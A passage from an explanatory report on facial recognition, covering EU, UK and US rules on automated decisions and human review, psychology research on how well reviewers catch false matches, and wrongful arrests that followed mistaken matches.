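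The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, which concerned credit scores. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain her score. The agency described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (CJEU, 2023). It found that the score itself met all three conditions, because the lender drew "strongly" on it and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

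The court thus treated the agency's score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the ruling depended heavily on the finding of fact about what banks did with low scores. There was also a practical reason for the ruling. If only the refusal had counted as the decision, the bank would have had to give the woman an explanation it could not provide, while the agency, which could provide it, would have had no duty to do so.

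Suppose a guard removes a customer from a shop because the software has matched her face with a picture of a known shoplifter. If he never compares the two pictures, the software has made the decision and he only carries it out. If he compares them but acts on almost every alert, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the alert itself may be the decision, especially where an outside company runs the matching and sends alerts to its client shops, much as SCHUFA sent scores to banks. The shop could argue that being asked to leave is not a significant effect. That might be true of one visit to one shop, but less so of a ban from every branch of the only supermarket in town. The 2018 guidelines mention exclusion as one of the more serious effects.

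If Article 22 does apply, the removal is almost certainly unlawful, since people on a list of suspected shoplifters have not consented to it and few laws would authorise expelling them automatically. If the guard's check is real, Article 22 does not prohibit the removal, but the shop still needs a legal basis for scanning everyone's faces, which is often the harder requirement to meet.

One difficulty with applying the ruling to face matching is that reviewers may agree with the software often because its alerts are usually correct or because they approve everything. In the Met's figures, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct, so an excellent reviewer and one who approved every alert would both have agreed with the software more than 99% of the time. They can be distinguished only by how they treat the few alerts that are wrong.

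When an officer checks an alert, sees that the man in front of him is not the person it identified and lets him walk past, he has made no decision against anyone, so Article 22 and the equivalent police rules do not prohibit anything here. His rejection is still evidence that reviewers in his force can reject a match and sometimes do, which helps the force defend the stops it makes. But a single rejection is weak evidence. Queensland's Revenue Office rejected one case in six, and would have a much stronger argument if these rules applied there.

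Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an operator could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and still be taking automated decisions in the SCHUFA sense, because the court considers how the whole process works in practice, while the Act's articles cover how the vendor and operator set it up. By the same reasoning, two people who both approve every alert without checking it would satisfy the letter of Article 14(5) of the Act but might still fail Article 22.

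### European rules for police decisions

Police work against crime falls under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exceptions for consent or contract. Such a decision may use biometric data if suitable safeguards are in place, so on paper the directive is more permissive about faces than the GDPR. For live recognition, Article 5 of the AI Act removes most of that leeway, because it forbids adverse legal decisions based solely on the system's output and has no exception for authorising laws. The same ban will apply to retrospective searches from December 2027.

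An arrest clearly has an adverse legal effect. A conversation in the street may have no legal effect if the person is free to leave, but being stopped in public by several officers who believe you are wanted could well count as a significant effect under the directive. An officer who stops someone based on an alert alone therefore has a weaker legal position than one who first compares the pictures. The SCHUFA ruling concerned the GDPR, not the directive, and it is uncertain how far judges would extend it to police.

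The Court of Justice had already considered human review in security work in June 2022, in a Belgian case about air passenger data. EU law lets authorities compare passengers' records with databases and risk criteria, but a person must review each positive match before the authorities act on it. The judges noted that reviewers had found that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrongly identified. They held that states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that practice is uniform, and must prefer the result of the human review to the machine's. Article 11 does not expressly require this much. The same requirements would suit a face-matching unit, particularly one like Greater Manchester's, which has no policy for its national database searches.

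### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions in the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define meaningful involvement further, but ministers may make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count.

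The reform mainly permitted many automated decisions that the old law prohibited. An organisation can now let software take a significant decision based on ordinary personal data, as long as it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. The rules are stricter for decisions based even partly on special category data, which includes biometric data used to identify people. For these, the organisation needs explicit consent, or it must show both that there is a substantial public interest and that the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. So a British operator could in principle automate a penalty notice based on a number plate, but it would struggle to automate a shop ban based on facial recognition.

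Whether the decision is the guard's depends almost entirely on whether his involvement is meaningful. It is probably his if he compares the pictures, can ignore the alert without getting into trouble, and has some idea how often the system errs. If he is told to remove anyone the system flags, the decision is not his, and the shop would need one of the exceptions. Its owner might argue that the ordinary right to turn customers away amounts to legal authorisation. That seems a weak basis for letting software exclude people, but no court has ruled on it.

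Parallel rules for police cover decisions with adverse effects. Such a decision can use sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that requires or authorises it. Police can also withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. An officer who rejects a match falls outside these rules for the same reason as in the EU. The stop of Shaun Thompson is a harder case, because the officers questioning him doubted the match but carried on. They treated him much as if they had not considered whether the software was right. The test of meaningful involvement concerns who took the decision, so meeting it does not ensure that the decision was good.

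British courts have also held that a human check does not replace other legal duties. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (August 2020), the Court of Appeal considered whether the force had properly investigated the risk that its software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that it never intervened unless two people, including a police officer, had decided to act on the match. The judges accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not satisfy the force's equality duty, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers. The same objection applies to the Home Office's later defence of the national database, that trained officers review every result.

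### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition, and no federal statute requires a person to review a match. The Fourth Amendment requires police to have probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed an offence, before they make an arrest. Judges decide how much a match contributes to probable cause, except where a state legislature has set a rule. More than a dozen states have passed some limit on police facial recognition, and differences in the wording of these laws affect what an officer can do.

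| State and year | Rule on using a match |
|---|---|
| Washington, 2020 | Not the sole basis for probable cause; decisions with legal or similarly significant effects need "meaningful human review" |
| Maine, 2021 | Does not establish probable cause for an arrest, search or seizure without other evidence |
| Colorado, 2022 | Much the same as Washington |
| Alabama, 2022 | Not the sole basis for probable cause or for an arrest |
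| Virginia, 2022 | Police may not include it in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant; a defendant may use it as evidence of innocence |
| Maryland, 2024 | Not the sole basis for probable cause or positive identification; police need additional, independently obtained evidence |

Washington and Colorado come closest to the European approach. Both define meaningful human review as review by people who have the authority to alter the decision and are trained in the software's capabilities and limitations. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, neither law mentions automation bias or requires more than one reviewer.

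The other rules in the table limit how much weight a match can carry, regardless of who has checked it. "Sole basis" is the weakest wording, because almost any second fact will satisfy it. An officer could add that the suspect lives in the same city, or that a witness picked him out of a line-up, even if he was in the line-up because of the match. To address this, Maryland requires the additional evidence to be independently obtained. Virginia went furthest by keeping the match out of the warrant application, but a magistrate who reads an affidavit with no mention of facial recognition may not realise that the investigation began with it, and so has no reason to ask how good the match was.

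These clauses cover arrests, searches and warrants. Police can briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, and most of the statutes do not specify whether a match alone is enough for that. Some states restrict live recognition separately, and Washington generally requires a warrant for it outside emergencies. The police statutes do not cover store security guards. A retailer's main federal risk is enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. In December 2023, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years, after false alerts had led staff to follow and accuse customers.

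Where there is no statute, the rule usually comes from the police department. Under the New York Police Department's procedure, published in 2020, a match is an investigative lead that does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. Detroit's policy, adopted in 2019, requires a second examiner and a supervisor to agree with the first before the result goes to an investigator, a stricter review than most of the statutes require.

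An officer who breaks such a policy can be disciplined, but the breach does not make an arrest unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that an arrest based on probable cause was valid under the Fourth Amendment even though state law did not authorize it. A defendant arrested in breach of a department's facial recognition policy, or even of a state statute, therefore has to show that police lacked probable cause or find a remedy in state law.

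## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Laws that call for human review, such as the AI Act and Washington's statute, rely on trained people being able to tell false matches from true ones. Psychologists have tested this ability for decades, mostly with pairs of photographs. In these experiments, reviewers reject most false matches but accept a substantial minority, and they accept more of them after being told that the faces match.

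### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred picture because they have seen that face in many lights and from many angles, but a reviewer comparing strangers has only the two pictures. A different lens or ten years of ageing can make two pictures of the same person look like different people, and strangers of the same sex, age and colouring can look alike. Even with sharp, evenly lit, front-facing photographs, people get up to 20% of comparisons wrong, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017). Guessing would score 50% on most laboratory tests. Average accuracy across the tests often falls between 60% and 90%, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026).

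Doing the job every day does not seem to help people match faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Students came to the officers' desks, and the officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photograph showed that student or a similar-looking one. They rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the wrong ones. The task was easier than checking real passports because the photographs were only days old. The researchers also had to find each lookalike among 17 students of the same sex, while a real impostor can search much harder for a resemblance.

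Officers with twenty years' service did no better than recent recruits. On a standard test of 40 pairs of faces, the officers averaged 79%, against 81% for the general public. Nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. White and colleagues suggest that experience doesn't help because officers rarely find out whether a decision was right. Scores also varied widely, with some officers making no mistakes and others scoring below 70%.

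### Separating ability from habit

Two reviewers can get the same percentage of correct answers for different reasons. One may be good at comparing faces, while the other approves almost everything in a queue where almost everything is a true match. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates sensitivity (how well a person tells true matches from false ones) from response bias (how readily the person says "same").

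Both measures use the share of true matches that a reviewer accepts, H, and the share of false matches that the reviewer accepts, F. The formula for sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who accepts 84% of true matches and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who accepts both equally often, by approving everything or tossing a coin, has a d′ of 0.

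The criterion, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, measures response bias. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards "different", and a negative value means a lean towards "same". If the first reviewer became more willing to say "same", H and F might rise to 93% and 31%. Sensitivity would still be about 2, but the reviewer would let through twice as many false matches. Training in face comparison would not fix this, because the reviewer's ability to tell faces apart has not changed.

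### How many false matches get through

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of reviewers against current software. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. These thresholds divided the false matches into three bands, from loosest to strictest. The researchers picked the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers in each band and added the three lowest-scoring true pairs that still passed every threshold.

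They then showed the pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each volunteer judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm, without a time limit, on a seven-point scale from certain the people were different to certain they were the same. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. They accepted 67% of the true matches. Between those bands, sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24, and the criterion from 0.46 to 0.18. The calculation uses the same 67% for every band, so the criterion falls automatically when people accept more false matches. Edakoth and colleagues interpret the lower criterion as a weaker tendency to answer "different", but the pairs came in random order, so volunteers could not have adopted a more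 lenient standard for one band. The simpler explanation is that strangers whom the software rates as very similar also look more alike to people.

The table applies these rates to a million comparisons of different people. The middle rate, about 10%, follows from the sensitivity and criterion the researchers report for that band.

| Band (rate of false matches at its two thresholds) | False matches per million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | Wrong approvals |
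|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| Middle (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 90 | about 10% | 9 |
| Strictest (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 9 | 21% | 2 |

An operator who chose the loosest threshold would get the false matches from all three bands, and the reviewer would wrongly approve about 88 of them. With the threshold set at 1 in 100,000, the reviewer would wrongly approve about 2. A handful of even closer lookalikes, which score above the strictest band, would add at most one wrong approval to either total. A stricter threshold therefore leads to far fewer wrong approvals, although each false match that remains is harder to catch. The 21% is not a reason for operators to loosen their settings to make the reviewer's job easier.

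The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band to estimate roughly the worst that reviewers would do there. The figures of 77 and 2 are therefore probably too high for an ordinary mix of false matches. The choice was very selective in the loosest band, where the researchers picked three of the roughly 2,000 false matches each algorithm must have produced, and less so in the strictest band, where each had only about 20. The 67% comes from difficult true matches, and reviewers would presumably accept more of the easy ones. Volunteers also saw three false pairs for every true one, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

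The experiment used a small collection of photographs, though, which makes the results look better than they would in a police search. In the UK's Police National Database, which holds 19 million custody pictures, a threshold that wrongly matched one pair in a million would return about 19 wrong faces for each search. An operator who wanted fewer would have to set a stricter threshold than the experiment covered, and the strangers it still matched would look even more alike. Edakoth and colleagues had too few such pairs to test, but they expect reviewers to do worse on them.

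How often volunteers accepted false matches also varied by algorithm. In the strictest band, the reported figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, even though all four algorithms had similar error rates. Edakoth and colleagues argue that a buyer should consider how easily people can spot an algorithm's mistakes. Similarly, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person's success in catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the person's skill. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs to that band. About 200 volunteers judged each set, so the percentages are precise for those particular faces but much less precise for the algorithm overall. A buyer would need results from many more pairs before preferring one product for this reason.

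### Does a second reviewer help?

For some uses of facial recognition, the AI Act requires two people to check a match, on the assumption that the second will catch what the first misses. If two reviewers each accept 21% of the hardest false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false match 4.4% of the time (0.21 × 0.21). If the same resemblance misleads both reviewers, the rate stays near 21% despite the second check.

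The truth probably lies in between, even when the reviewers never speak to each other, because some pairs fool many people and others fool almost nobody. If p is the chance that a reviewer accepts a particular false match, then

chance that both accept = (average of p)² + variance of p,

where the variance measures how much p differs from one pair to another. Suppose that half the false matches fool 2% of reviewers and the other half fool 40%. The average is still 21%, but both reviewers will accept about 8% of the pairs, nearly twice what the simple multiplication gives. Police would reduce the overlap by choosing reviewers who make different kinds of mistake, but nobody has published the figures for a police team.

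The second check also leads to more true matches being rejected. If both reviewers must say yes, the share of difficult true matches that get through falls from 67% to about 45%, assuming they judge independently. Some of the people police then fail to stop will be dangerous. An operator can avoid part of this loss by combining the two opinions differently, such as by averaging the reviewers' ratings of how likely the match is, so that a confident reviewer can outweigh a hesitant one.

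Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used data from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners, who had each rated 84 pairs of faces. They averaged the ratings of every possible pair of people. Averaging helped most when the two were about equally good. When one was much better, the average was often worse than that person's ratings alone. This suggests that a police force would gain little by pairing a skilled examiner with whoever happened to be free, at least if it gave the two opinions equal weight.

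Phillips and colleagues tested whether averaging a person's face-matching ratings with an algorithm's improved accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random pair of photos of the same person is rated higher than a random pair showing different people, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A person who scored 0.855 could still improve on an algorithm that scored 0.947 when their ratings were averaged, but most people who scored below 0.855 made the result worse than the algorithm's own. The people in the study judged the faces without knowing the algorithm's rating, which police reviewers rarely do.

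### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

An alert tells the reviewer that the software has found a match, which could influence a decision that is supposed to be independent. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested this with 376 volunteers, of whom the researchers analysed 343. Everyone rated the same twelve pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a "same" or "different" label, supposedly from a computer or another person. The researchers reversed the labels for half of the volunteers, so each pair appeared with both labels.

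| Label on the pair | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| "Same" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

The label clearly shifted the criterion, while the differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error. Volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to call them the same. This counts against an earlier explanation that labels distract people from the pictures. For borderline pairs, the effect was large enough to change "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the two were the same person.

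Labels had almost the same effect on volunteers whether they came from a person or a computer, although the volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement more than the computer's. Two reviewers should therefore record their answers separately, since the first reviewer's answer is likely to influence the second much as the software's output does.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people matching faces did worse when a label gave the wrong answer than when it left the question open. Telling people to ignore the labels did not remove their influence. After a round in which every label was correct, participants relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones returned, according to the summary in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. A police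 reviewer whose last two hundred alerts were all correct is in a similar position.

Good software still helps most people. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. Agreeing with the system every time would have given them 92.3%, so they must have overruled many correct verdicts.

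Most participants also failed to correct the system when it was wrong. On those pairs, their accuracy fell after they saw the verdict, by 31% of its starting value when they had ten seconds to look and by about 45% when they had two or five seconds. People who had been guessing switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time, while people who had been certain did so in only 7% of cases. The larger drop under time pressure was not statistically significant, but the system made just two errors at each speed, too few to show whether time pressure matters. Participants also could not look at the pictures again after the verdict appeared, whereas a reviewer at a screen normally can.

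*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) identified a relatively skilled group of participants who outperformed the system when they had its help, although the average participant did not. Choosing reviewers by testing them looks more promising than relying on a short training course.

It is less clear whether reviewers should see the similarity score. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues gave one group a score and another a plain "match" or "mismatch", using a system that made no errors on their 160 pairs. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody reached 100%. The group without scores became more inclined to say "match" and was overconfident about borderline pairs. In an experiment with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues found that scores raised overall accuracy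 by about one percentage point but did not help when the system was wrong. A score seems to help a reviewer who understands the threshold and is suspicious of scores just above it, but it does not correct a confident mistake by the software.

### Candidate lists and trained examiners

Retrospective searches are harder for the reviewer, who must compare one face with a list of lookalikes. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built such lists with software from Cognitec, whose algorithm searches the Police National Database. The software chose eight faces for each list from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Half the lists contained an older picture of the person being searched for. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or reject them all.

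| Group | Number of people | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

The passport staff, who checked an average of 60 lists a day, were no better than people who had never seen one. Examiners were much better, but seven people is a very small group, and nobody knows whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent made the difference. The examiners missed the right face as often as everyone else but less often picked a wrong face, the error that matters most to an innocent person. They were still wrong on nearly a third of the lists.

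Software has improved in the eleven years since then, so it probably puts the right person near the top of the list more often, but that does not make the remaining faces easier to tell apart. White and colleagues thought their participants did worse than people in older experiments partly because software searching a million pictures finds closer lookalikes than a researcher choosing from a few hundred.

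They also compared results by the ethnicity of the person in the picture. Participants were right on 52% of lists for non-white people and 48% for white people. They had expected the reverse, because earlier research showed that people are worse with faces of other ethnic groups. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have had more white lookalikes to choose from. They had not planned this comparison, and the pattern could differ in a custody database with a different ethnic make-up.

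A more recent paper, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, reports that courses lasting hours or days improve a person's face matching by about 6% or not at all. The 27 examiners in the data that Phillips and colleagues used had far more preparation, so a force should not expect its reviewers to perform like them after a one-day course.

Changing the screen layout may be a cheaper way to reduce these mistakes. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on the system that Italian police use, which always returns 50 candidates. The 180 untrained participants saw a face for five seconds and then a list of candidates. When the person was not on the list, participants wrongly picked someone 28% of the time if they saw a grid of faces on each screen, 41% if they saw a column of four at a time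 and 40% if they saw one face at a time. The difference between the grid and single faces, however, fell just short of statistical significance.

Participants who opened more side-by-side comparisons made more false picks, perhaps only because unsure participants kept checking. Showing each face's percentage similarity to the target had no clear effect on overall accuracy. Italian operators can already choose between a grid and a column, so their department could recommend the grid at no cost. But participants had to remember the target face unless they opened a comparison, and each saw only ten lists, so police should test the result with their own staff before relying on it.

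### Rare errors

As the software improves, reviewers see fewer false matches and may stop expecting them. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, which Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched. They missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when only a tenth of all pairs were mismatched.

Later evidence is mixed. Kokje and colleagues showed 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs, with advice from a real algorithm. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of each block. Accuracy did not differ significantly between blocks, but participants became more willing to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. The 5% block had only two mismatches, so one unusually easy or difficult pair could have changed the result. Feedback could also explain the difference from Papesh and Goldinger's experiment, where participants learned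 after each decision whether they were right. This may have taught them that "match" was usually the safe answer.

The split between correct and false alerts can be more uneven in police use than in any of these tests. Only 10 of the Met's 2,077 alerts were false. A reviewer who performed on them exactly as the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study did with the strictest band would stop about 8 of the 10 false alerts but also reject about 680 correct ones. A reviewer who approved every alert would make more correct decisions overall.

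Officers on the street surely accept more true matches than those volunteers did, since most of their alerts will not be borderline. But they also feel a pull towards agreeing with the system, and signal detection theory gives an idea of its size. A reviewer with the sensitivity measured in the strictest band, 1.24, who relaxed the criterion from 0.18 to −0.5 would accept 87% of true matches instead of 67%, but also 45% of false matches instead of 21%. The force would see fewer missed suspects and might well regard the change as an improvement.

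Long shifts add to the problem because people get worse at comparing faces the longer they do it, while software does not, as Hua and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. This matters most for analysts who have many searches waiting for review.

Reviewers of weapon alerts may develop the opposite habit of dismissing alerts, because guns are so rare in schools that most alerts could easily be false. The consequences of missing a real gun discourage this habit. The closest tested task is luggage screening, in which a person looks for a dangerous object in an X-ray image with help from software. In that task too, people with a good automated aid have scored below the aid working alone, according to Hua and colleagues. But a screener usually has a still picture of a closed bag and can ask for a search, while the reviewer of a school camera may have only a few frames of a moving child.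 The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such a reviewer would mistake a harmless object for a gun.

### From the laboratory to the street

Laboratory pictures are usually sharp, frontal and well lit, but street camera footage often is not, which makes faces harder to match for both people and software. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision shifted people's judgements more when the faces were masked. Scarves and hoods may have a similar effect, although the experiment did not include them.

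An officer in the street also has advantages over a volunteer. The officer can ask for a name, look for a tattoo or scar that the software ignores, or see from a driving licence that the match is wrong. Looking at the person instead of a picture is a limited advantage, since the Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of wrong photographs with the bearer standing in front of them. An officer can learn a name or see a licence only after stopping someone, so these checks don't prevent a wrongly matched person from being stopped.

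Volunteers have nothing at stake, whereas an officer may fear letting a violent offender go or stopping an innocent person in public. Mueller and colleagues expect that people who know the consequences of missing a false document would be less inclined to say "match", and suggest testing this with police and border staff. For an officer looking for a wanted person, the more obvious danger is letting that person go, so knowing the consequences could make the officer more likely to accept a false match.

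Field observations of officers checking live alerts are scarce. The best known are by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who watched six of the Met's ten trial deployments and published their findings in July 2019. They could assess 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 of these not credible and decided to act on the other 26, but four of the people disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched to the watchlist and 8 correctly.

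If all 16 rejections were right, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 false matches, a little over half. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers rejected 79% even in the strictest band. The comparison is rough, because nobody established who the 16 rejected people were, and the four who disappeared could change the figure slightly. The Met's software was also far less accurate then, so most alerts were false and officers had good reason to be sceptical. They still wrongly stopped 14 people. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume in favour of stopping someone once the system had raised an alert.

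## How does a wrong match lead to an arrest?

After a retrospective search, several people may act on a name and an old photograph before any officer meets the suspect. Each is supposed to check the earlier steps, but in most of the known wrongful arrests they judged the same resemblance again, so their agreement added much less evidence than it seemed to.

### From footage to a name

An investigator first chooses a picture, and the search can go ahead even if the picture is poor. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how detectives in St. Louis looked for a man who had beaten a security guard on a train platform. Their image, from a camera on a parked bus, showed a face partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The manual for the city's system calls for high-quality images, but the software still returned several names, including that of Christopher Gatlin, whom police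 later arrested.

Investigators can also alter the picture. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that New York's police watchdog found that the department's software included a paintbrush tool, which department policy did not permit. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively. If an investigator paints in a hidden cheek, the search is based partly on a guess.

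The software then returns a list of candidates who look like the culprit, so even an innocent candidate will share many of the culprit's features. An analyst may still justify picking one by naming shared features, as the Met requires. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after an image examiner for the state of Michigan chose him from hundreds of candidates. She later testified that she "loved" the pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips.

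Differences between the suspect and the matched person are more useful to an analyst than similarities. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, a list of cases that Yu and Wessler compiled for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), includes several differences that police overlooked. Michael Oliver, unlike the suspect in his case, had tattoos covering both arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect in his.

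An analyst can pick the wrong person by trusting the software's ranking. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints at the top of a list. Ignoring the ranking can also lead to a wrong match. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that in November 2025 South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested over stalking offences. He had appeared 32nd on a candidate list, so someone had chosen him over 31 faces that the software rated as more similar.

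A second analyst might catch such a mistake, but departments do not always make sure that one checks. New York requires a peer review and a supervisor's approval before a candidate goes to an investigator. The watchdog found that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review. Police units had also failed to document peer reviews, so it is hard to verify that they took place.

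### Why a witness adds little

Investigators often then show a witness the suspect's picture in a photo line-up, among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The fillers protect an innocent suspect because a witness with a poor memory is as likely to pick one of them as to pick him. This works only if he looks no more like the culprit than they do. But the software finds a suspect because he resembles the culprit, while officers choose the fillers to resemble the suspect, so he will usually look the most like the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post, "Of course they're going to pick him."

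A short calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. The odds that the suspect is guilty change as follows:

odds after the pick = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one)

Suppose the police suspect a man because a caller overheard him boasting about the crime, and they show a witness his photograph with those of five fillers. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. The police didn't find him by his appearance, so if he is innocent, he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness who always picks someone will choose him one time in six. Being picked therefore multiplies the odds that he is guilty by 3.6 (0.6 ÷ 1/6), which raises a 50% chance of guilt to 78%.

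Now suppose the software found him. If he is an innocent lookalike, the witness might pick him half the time, so the pick multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2 and raises a 50% chance of guilt to 55%. If the chance was 10%, because the culprit may well not be in the database, it rises to 12%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The closer the resemblance, the closer the multiplier gets to 1, where the witness's choice adds no evidence. A witness's confidence does not rule out a mistake, since a witness can also be confident about an innocent man who closely resembles the culprit.

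Evidence unrelated to appearance keeps its full value, because an innocent lookalike is no more likely than any other innocent person to have left fingerprints at the scene or to have had his phone nearby. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that pointed to another man.

Officers can make a line-up less reliable by influencing the witness. The security guard in St. Louis had a brain injury and told detectives he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept this, and one encouraged him to imagine the men in stocking caps. He then chose Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.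 A judge who watched the video of the line-up excluded the identification from evidence, and prosecutors dropped the case.

### From a name to a warrant

A judge reviewing an arrest warrant request depends on the officer's summary, which may not reveal how the investigation began. In Gatlin's case, the police complaint stated only that he "has been identified". The Post found similar wording in many of the cases it reviewed.

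Police can also receive a name without learning that it came from facial recognition software. Yu and Wessler describe how Maryland police sought Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, for bank fraud. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the culprit to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through such software. The investigator told police in one county that software had produced the name. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. One search thus led to three investigations, two of which seemed to be supported by another force's work. Williams had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

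### Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that police made nearly all of these mistakes in his case. His amended complaint of July 2026, published as the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), gives his side, not a court's findings. His lawyers believe but have not confirmed some details, including how police obtained the image.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to take two pictures of what Dillon's lawyers believe was the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigating officer had the footage itself but sent images to neighbouring agencies. In December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied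 that a facial recognition search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not tell the investigating officer how many other candidates there were or what their scores were. The 93% is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man.

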